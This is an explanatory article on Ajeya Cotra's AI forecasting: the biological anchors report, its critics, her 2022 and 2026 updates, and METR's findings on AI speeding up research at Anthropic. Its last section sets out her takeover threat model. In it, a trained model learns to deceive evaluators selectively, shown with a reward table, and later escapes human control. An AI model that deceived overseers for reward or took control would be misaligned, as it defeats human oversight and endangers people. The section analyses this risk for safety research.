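# Ajeya Cotra on AI timelines, AI takeover and the supervision of advanced AI

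## How the biological anchors report forecast transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts the development of advanced AI and studies the risk that people lose control of it. She earned a degree in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, then spent about nine years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. She led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and contributed to its AI strategy in 2025, according to METR's profile, *Ajeya Cotra*. She now assesses loss-of-control risks at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She and the journalist Kelsey Piper started Planned Obsolescence, a blog about where AI development may lead.

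Cotra's best-known work, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when somebody could afford enough computing to train an AI system that transforms the world economy. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, had written that such AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra explained how the forecast would affect Open Philanthropy's funding. If there was a credible story for arrival in 10 to 20 years, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could aim it at particular institutions and techniques, since the ones that mattered would probably exist already. If she had found no plausible story for arrival in the next 30 years, slower work would have looked better, such as reaching high-school students or influencing political parties.

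### What the report set out to estimate

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To make this measurable, Cotra defined it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. The definition doesn't specify how the system works internally, which is convenient for a funder but makes forecasting harder. So she narrowed the question to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it, and tried to estimate the year in which training one would become affordable.

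The biological anchors report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training a model takes a certain total number of these operations. That total falls over time through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less computation.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an earlier forecast of this kind in 1988. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, extended the trend in computer speeds, and expected human-level AI around 2010. Cotra told Filan that forecasts in this tradition mostly landed between 2010 and 2030, and that they left out the search for a program to run, without which a computer fast enough to run a brain is of little use. Her report is mainly an attempt to estimate how much computation that search would take.

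### From the brain to a training run

The calculation starts with an estimate of how much computation the brain does, for which Cotra relied on work by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal. Each fires about once a second, and imitating one firing takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP, which makes roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A common objection is that the brain must do more computation somewhere, for instance inside the neurons. But there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total.

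Engineers tend to do worse than evolution. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make. This was a reason to expect a transformative model to be a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than the brain. But such a model can do without some human abilities, which lowers the estimate by about one order of magnitude. Cotra settled on 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model handles as much material as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The net tenfold increase is a judgement, and she put wide error bars around it.

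Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Networks in 2020 typically used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input, and a model keeping pace with human speech and reactions would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. These ranges allow for 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

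The formula for training computation is then

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds per data point, P is the number of parameters, and the bracket gives the number of data points. K and α come from the record of how much data existing models needed. Cotra's central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. Size therefore counts twice. A tenfold larger model costs ten times as much to run on each data point and also needs more of them, and training ends up some 60 times dearer.

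In one small-scale example, Cotra applies the formula to a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. The model would have somewhat less than a mouse's brainpower, at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, and a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds). With K at 1,700, it would need about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, so training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (The report prints 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but its answer fits 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that is $200 million, and Cotra thought this cost was enough to explain why nobody had done it.

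### Horizon length

Horizon length is how much experience a model needs before it is possible to tell whether a change made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months of experience for one that learns how to master a new profession. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

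The case for long horizons rests on how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a human in almost any language-based job. A model that transforms the economy would have to learn new work about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. She thought it more likely that training would have to produce a model that learns quickly, much as evolution produced animals that do. Natural selection works a generation at a time, so on a naive reading one data point for this ability takes months or years.

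There are several ways round this. Human supervisors can immediately reward behaviour that will help later, as parents praise children for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those steps. Skills learned on short tasks may also simply carry over to longer ones. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

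A toy calculation in the report shows how uncertain the effect of these shortcuts was. It assumes that a fixed fraction of training goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. The compute needed for training differs by a factor of more than 100,000 between the two cases, and no evidence available in 2020 could settle which fraction was right. Cotra therefore split the range of horizons into three bands, each a thousandfold wide, and treated them as separate hypotheses.

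### The six anchors and their weights

Those three bands are the neural-network anchors. Three more anchors derive their figures from biology in other ways. Cotra weights each anchor by her probability that it describes the training run using the least compute that would have worked with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
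| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, 1.7 weeks to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
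| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She then applied a market argument to all the anchors. The most expensive training run in a published paper, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a slightly larger run were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would presumably have paid for one already. So she ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of everything from there up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

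For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, using 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She had researched these figures less than any others, but she argued that the total is generous. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than animal nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

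The genome anchor is based on the human genome, which specifies a brain in about 750 megabytes. Perhaps researchers could search a similarly small space, but Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. If it were that easy, a model that learns video games quickly would have cost a little over $2 million, yet several attempts at that kind of learning had not succeeded.

Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought it 80 percent likely that this anchor, or one requiring less compute, would work. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to cut the horizon by a factor of hundreds or a thousand, though probably not by a million. She presented these estimates as considered opinions.

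### From computation to a date

The estimates so far cover only what a developer would have needed in 2020. The report turns them into a forecast using three trends, which the research group Epoch AI summarized in 2022. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, a pace that later proved much too slow. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* repeats Cotra's own statement that she spent relatively little time on these three inputs.

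The medium-horizon anchor has a median horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 3 × 10^4 seconds. Multiplying this by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and by the roughly 10^14 data points that the anchor's median implies gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP for the training run. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the run would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output.

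In the forecast for 2044, a dollar buys about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 800 times as much as in 2020. Spending has reached its ceiling, a little over $400 billion if the American economy grows 3 percent a year, which buys about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Better algorithms have halved the requirement every two and a half years, reducing it by the same factor of nearly 800, to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. The computation that developers can buy therefore roughly equals the computation required that year.

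This calculation is a little too simple, because Cotra assumed the trends would flatten out and capped the total gain from algorithms at between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. A hundredfold cap would move the crossing to about 2051. Still, a requirement spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude can yield a forecast because the trends close large gaps quickly. A tenfold gap takes about two and a half years to close while all three trends continue, and about four years after spending reaches its ceiling. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by only a few years.

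The full model makes this comparison for each year from 2025 to 2100. It uses a single number for the affordable computation and a probability distribution for the required computation, and the forecast for each year is the share of the distribution below that number. Cotra gave a 10 percent probability to all the anchors being too low and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case, so the forecast can never exceed 90 percent.

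In Epoch AI's summary, the model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The probability reached 10 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, when shortages of data or the demands of testing and regulation could hold developers back, and too low for the distant future, when somebody might have found another route. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave her overall estimate from 2020 as roughly 15 percent by 2036, slightly above the threshold that Open Philanthropy cared about.

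### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has argued about such forecasts since the 1990s, thought the whole exercise was misconceived. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) makes his case in a series of dialogues, first with an imaginary Moravec and finally with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Only the available computing power can be graphed, and the amount needed is almost entirely unknown. Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right, since supercomputers reached his target in 2008, but his AI forecast still failed.

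On this view, a better biological estimate would not improve the forecast, because evolution, brains and engineers use computation in such different ways that the total for one is no guide to the total for another. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict the arrival of AI from the year in which computers can draw 20 watts.

The wattage comparison is less damaging than it sounds. By 2020 researchers had good evidence that neural networks improve in a regular way as training computation grows, but no similar evidence links their abilities to running on 20 watts. His criticism of how the report treats algorithms is stronger. If progress halves the computation required every two or three years, a researcher in 2006 with about 50 times the computing power used in 2021 should have been able to match the AI of 2021. But in 2006 hardly anyone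 could train a network more than a few layers deep. Besides reducing the computation needed, new methods sometimes make possible what the old ones could not have done with any amount of computation people could obtain, and a steady halving time doesn't account for that.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, the joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. The 2020 report's median of 2050 fits it exactly. That is a reason to be suspicious of how Cotra chose her inputs, but it does not show which input, if any, is wrong.

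Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Karnofsky had published the core of a reply in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He conceded that the method proceeds as if developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't, and that it treats computation as the only serious obstacle, which it probably isn't. But he argued that the method can still bound timelines. By 2060 developers should be able to afford even the huge training runs that the long-horizon anchor calls for, and they will have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He would therefore find it mildly surprising if nobody had built transformative AI by then, whatever the method.

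Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at at least 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The 2060 estimate relied heavily on judgement. "Mild surprise" would normally mean 60 to 65 percent to him, but he lowered the figure because he felt that the burden of proof lay with people predicting something so drastic.

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a soft upper bound. Such a bound holds only if the compute-intensive method would work, and he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would level off not far beyond GPT-3. That prediction now looks wrong, although nobody has run exactly the test he described, because developers have since added other kinds of training. Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), credits Cotra with having been right about scaling,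 though not about the date.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent also points out that if more efficient methods are sure to come along, the estimate is predictably too high, which makes it an upper bound after all. Yudkowsky answered by separating two claims. The first is that we can learn very little about dates from the biological method, and the second is that his own view of AI implies that Cotra's dates are too late. The second claim needs its own evidence, and the essay gives little beyond the general point that researchers look for more efficient methods.

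He did establish that the median of 2052 deserves little trust as a best guess, because it is the year in which one expensive route becomes affordable, and the first developers to succeed will probably take another. Karnofsky defended the report as an upper bound on cost. Such a bound can support the claim that transformative AI is likely by a certain year, but not that it is unlikely before then, because a cheaper route may turn up at any time. Karnofsky nonetheless said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 percent. One of his reasons, taken from the report, was that developers could hardly afford the necessary training runs by then if long-horizon tasks turn out to matter. That reason holds only if nobody finds a cheaper route. Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach to AI within 15 years, but that was his own judgement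 and not a result of the report's model. He also thought that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments, which the anchors do not measure.

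## How Cotra's timelines shortened and how the forecasts have fared

In August 2022, two years after doing most of the work on the biological anchors report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15 percent. She said the change came mostly from thinking about the subject and talking to people, and less from events.

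### The reasons for the 2022 update

The most important reason Cotra's timelines shortened was that she lowered the bar for what a model would have to do. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because the faster field would soon produce the more general system. If that system were ten years of human work away, for example, AI that made the field ten times faster could produce it in about one year. One field should also be easier to automate than all of them, so the model could be smaller.

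The lower bar also weakened the case for long horizons. Cotra still saw little evidence that a human-like ability to pick up new skills could be trained with modest compute, but a model that writes code for AI experiments might not need that ability. Its tasks could stay similar to its training data, and code is plentiful. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the experimentation behind it.

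She therefore gave significant weight to an anchor that required less computation, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model needs about one subjective second per data point, whereas the 2020 short-horizon anchor averaged about 32, so training takes about a thirtieth of the computation.

Cotra also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated. She had projected progress in hardware and algorithms as a function of time alone, although it also depends on investment, which profitable AI products would increase, and early AI systems might do some of the research. Two smaller reasons for her shorter timelines were that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

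Cotra also saw a few reasons for longer timelines. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameter count, faster than she had assumed, which makes a brain-sized model more expensive to train. Companies had also been slower to sell products based on language models than she expected. She thought these reasons were much weaker than the ones for shorter timelines.

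None of the changes directly revised the rate of algorithmic progress. One reader, who had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested the computation required halves every year, asked whether Cotra still assumed two and a half years. Still, other forecasters' estimates would have made the model's answer worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median moves to about 2090 when some of the model's inputs come from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

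### What went wrong in the 2020 model

Scott Alexander blamed the algorithmic estimate when he reviewed Cotra's model in February 2026. His review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relies on a report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to check a similar model. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could speed up its own development, built that model in 2023 by adding this feedback loop to Cotra's.

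Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for companies being able to run training for longer. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI put the improvement at threefold a year. Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

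The medium-horizon anchor's estimate was 3 × 10^34 FLOP, between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs of 2020. Effective compute would take about 21 years to grow that much at the expected rate and 11 years at the actual one. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030 instead of 2043.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the oldest of them. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, equivalent to a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because, she argued, researchers had been able to optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but couldn't do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

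The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude and is slower on easy tasks than at the frontier, because researchers have already found the obvious improvements on easy tasks. Cotra's adjustment was only part of the error, since a halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, still far short of threefold.

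Alexander's corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but that is a weaker test than matching something that has happened. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander also passed on an objection to the model's starting point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far engineers fall short of evolution partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet the model uses the answer to set the computation required with 2020 methods, then reduces that requirement over time. At Cotra's rate of reduction, starting 20 years earlier would lower the requirement for any given year by a factor of about 250.

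Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested a different explanation in an exchange with Alexander. He said social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, so that if she had got the algorithmic rate right, some other input would have shifted to keep the result respectable. He was describing ordinary motivated thinking and did not accuse her of deceit. Alexander replied that he had come to doubt this after looking into it, because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one available and left Cotra little choice. Ngo pointed out that the 2022 update had shortened the timeline by changing about five other things.

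Alexander overstates how little choice she had. The passage he reprints from Cotra's report also cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which she decided not to examine in detail. A reader noted under Cotra's 2022 post that Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems. But having a choice is not evidence that she was biased. Cotra wrote in that post that a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to revise slowly. She also wrote that most people around her believed in short timelines and that she constantly heard hers were too long. If pressure shaped the 2020 figure, it probably came from outside that group.

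### The forecasts for 2026

By 2026 Cotra could make forecasts that somebody would be able to check within months. Several used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. (This is a different quantity from horizon length in the 2020 report.)

In January she predicted that the longest time horizon reported by METR would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she predicted more because recent progress looked faster. She had some reason not to go higher, since her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on almost every benchmark,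 although she had badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

She also gave probabilities for more extreme events in 2026:

- **Near-full automation of AI research, 10 percent.** The leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter.
- **AI that beats top experts, 5 percent.** One system would outperform the world's leading expert in any field, at similar cost and speed.
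- **Unrecoverable loss of control, 0.5 percent.** AI systems would operate outside any human control, and even the US military could not stop them.

The two less likely events depended mostly on the first. Cotra thought they would probably require somebody to automate AI research by the middle of the year, followed by very rapid progress.

Cotra withdrew the software forecast within two months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after its predecessor. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model, so the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the estimate literally. But of the 19 tasks in the suite that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.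 Agents had also done some precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

Cotra doubted that the measure would still make sense by then. People can hardly divide the work of debugging one fault, but a project lasting months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some copies supervising others. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

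In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Taken at face value, this means the abandoned January forecast was nearly right and the March revision was about four times too high. But METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in the older suite.

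The figures also don't fit one trend. Doubling every 3.6 months for nine months would have raised the figure from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to nearly 70. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high, which its interval easily allows, or the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones of the same length. The January forecast has the better claim to success, because it was about whatever METR reported by the end of the year, and Cotra expected METR to need new tasks.

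### The acceleration at Anthropic

Cotra made her most dramatic argument in November 2026, after her colleagues at METR had spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They studied internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half.

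The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess properly because, as METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

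In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argued that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. (She had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted version.) Effective compute grows at a rate c + s, where c is the growth rate of training computation and s the rate of algorithmic progress. If c stays the same and the total doubles, algorithmic progress must become faster by a factor m:

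c + ms = 2(c + s), so m = 2 + c/s

Cotra estimated m at perhaps 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a c/s between 0.5 and 1. She widened the range for m to 2–3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In the simple model Cotra used, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making progress three times faster with the same computation requires labour to be nine times faster. Her range of 2 to 3 for progress therefore becomes 4 to 9 for labour.

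Diminishing returns raise the required speed-up of labour further. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of this, the speed-up would have to be about tenfold. It would be as if every researcher could do ten days' work in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

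Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging but fairly weak, because self-reports are imprecise and her figure could easily have come out much lower or higher. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good and as concise as before.

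The table applies Cotra's method to other estimates of the overall acceleration, with c/s between 0.5 and 1 and before adjusting for diminishing returns. The 1.7 figure is the part of the acceleration that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's numbers.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
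| 1.7 times | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 | 16–25 |

METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3, so the implied speed-up of labour could range from about twofold to more than twentyfold. The result also depends on how much computation Anthropic spent on experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. If researchers had twice as much computation for experiments as the old trend predicted, Cotra's model would imply only half the speed-up of labour.

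Even so, her conclusion about Anthropic's safety policy doesn't depend on the tenfold figure. The policy's threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently, but Cotra interpreted METR's findings to mean that it already had.

### Superintelligence within a year?

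Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) describes the pattern as a twofold speed-up that becomes fourfold, then eightfold. If each doubling of the pace requires as much progress as Anthropic made in the past year, or about two years' worth at the old rate, the next doubling would take a year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. Superintelligence would then arrive within two years, however many doublings it requires. For it to arrive within one year, the pace must already be well above the past year's average, or superintelligence must require only a few more years of progress at the old rate.

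Either version assumes that each doubling of the pace takes no more progress than the last, but METR's data cover only about one doubling. It also assumes that computation for experiments never becomes the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings are evidence against the most extreme view of that limit, on which extra labour hardly helps. They don't test the more moderate view that computation caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He regards the report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. This distinction seems right, because Cotra's calculation estimates how much faster researchers are working today and cannot show what another tenfold increase would achieve.

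Tadepalli also questions the last step. AI that automates AI research may still lack data or experience in other fields, and METR did not investigate whether it could overcome this gap.

Before METR published its findings, the futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argued in part that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that argument because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clearer once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam's other main argument, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, still holds. The pace could double once even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself.

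METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is also a reason for caution. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Forecasters remain divided. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Later that month, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil saw a chance of about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which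 in 2022 was Cotra's median for transformative AI.

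## The argument that ordinary training leads to AI takeover

In July 2022, a month before she announced her shorter timelines, Cotra argued that the most straightforward way to build transformative AI would probably end in AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* follows an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do the work of a scientist. Magma uses human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), which means training one model on many kinds of task, with rewards based on human judgements of its results. The argument has eight steps:

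1. AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity.
2. HFDT is enough to produce a model that can advance science and technology by itself.
3. Safety work only corrects bad behaviour that people notice.
4. A model trained this way can make creative plans and understands how people train and judge it.
5. Those people make systematic errors, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty.
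6. Training therefore favours a model that plays the training game, doing whatever earns high reward, including deceiving the people who give it.
7. Once many copies of the model are at work in the world, people can no longer follow or control what they do.
8. At that point taking control serves the model better than obeying, whether it wants reward or something else.

The conclusion that takeover is more likely than not is conditional on the first three steps, which are assumptions. Cotra found the second plausible, and she adopted the other two to see what would happen if nobody took special precautions. She did not offer the conclusion as a forecast. She thought the story very unlikely to happen in exactly this form, because she expected slower progress and more specialised models.

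### Why deception would pay

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains Alex with reinforcement learning. Alex attempts tasks such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned higher rewards. All these methods existed in 2022, and Magma only applies them on a larger scale.

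Magma wants a model that can solve new scientific problems, so it rewards long-range planning and unusual solutions. Alex would need no special insight to understand its own situation, because it reads papers about machine learning, writes code for training other models and receives constant ratings from people, who probably also tell it what it is. Cotra compared Alex to a student who knows how a professor's political views affect grades.

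Her main example of human error is a hypothetical in which the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. She thought it would be very surprising if modern evaluators had no similar blind spots. They would also reward flattery and quick fixes that cause problems later.

Suppose Alex answers 100 questions during training and knows the truth about all of them, but its evaluators are wrong about five. Each answer earns one point if the evaluators think it is correct and nothing otherwise. Alex would score 95 if it answered honestly and 100 if it always told the evaluators what they believe.

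Now suppose Magma rechecks some answers later and, for any lie it finds, replaces the point with a 10-point penalty. Three of the five disputed questions are easy to check, and a lie about one of these has a 50 percent chance of being found. The other two are hard to check, and the chance is 1 percent. On average, a lie about an easy-to-check question earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 points, and a lie about a hard-to-check one earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89.

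| Strategy | Score without penalty | Average score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 95 | 95 |
| Always says what evaluators believe | 100 | 83.3 |
| Lies only about the two hard questions | 97 | 96.8 |

The penalty makes constant lying worse than honesty, but selective lying now beats both. A lie raises expected reward whenever the chance of discovery is below 1 in 11. A penalty of 100 would lower that threshold to 1 in 101, just enough to deter lies about the hard questions too. But Cotra expected Alex to learn things that no human knows, as the AI system AlphaGo did about Go, and the chance of discovering a lie about those may be close to zero. Even if Magma removed every opportunity to gain reward by deception, honesty would only match the reward from playing the training game, since a model playing the game would then behave honestly as well.

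Selective lying wins by less than two points here. The size of the margin matters because, as some researchers had suggested to Cotra, honesty might be simpler or more natural for a network to learn. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to the essay, she accepted that this might lead a network to learn honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward as lying. She expected the gap to be much larger, but the essay supports this with examples, not measurements.

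### From the laboratory to takeover

While Alex is in the laboratory, its deceptions do limited damage. It tells people what they want to hear, as many employees do, and Magma can still shut it down. Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. The copies think much faster than people, and their discoveries pay for more and better copies. Magma's staff are soon like somebody from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can see whether profits are rising but can no longer judge the individual decisions behind them.

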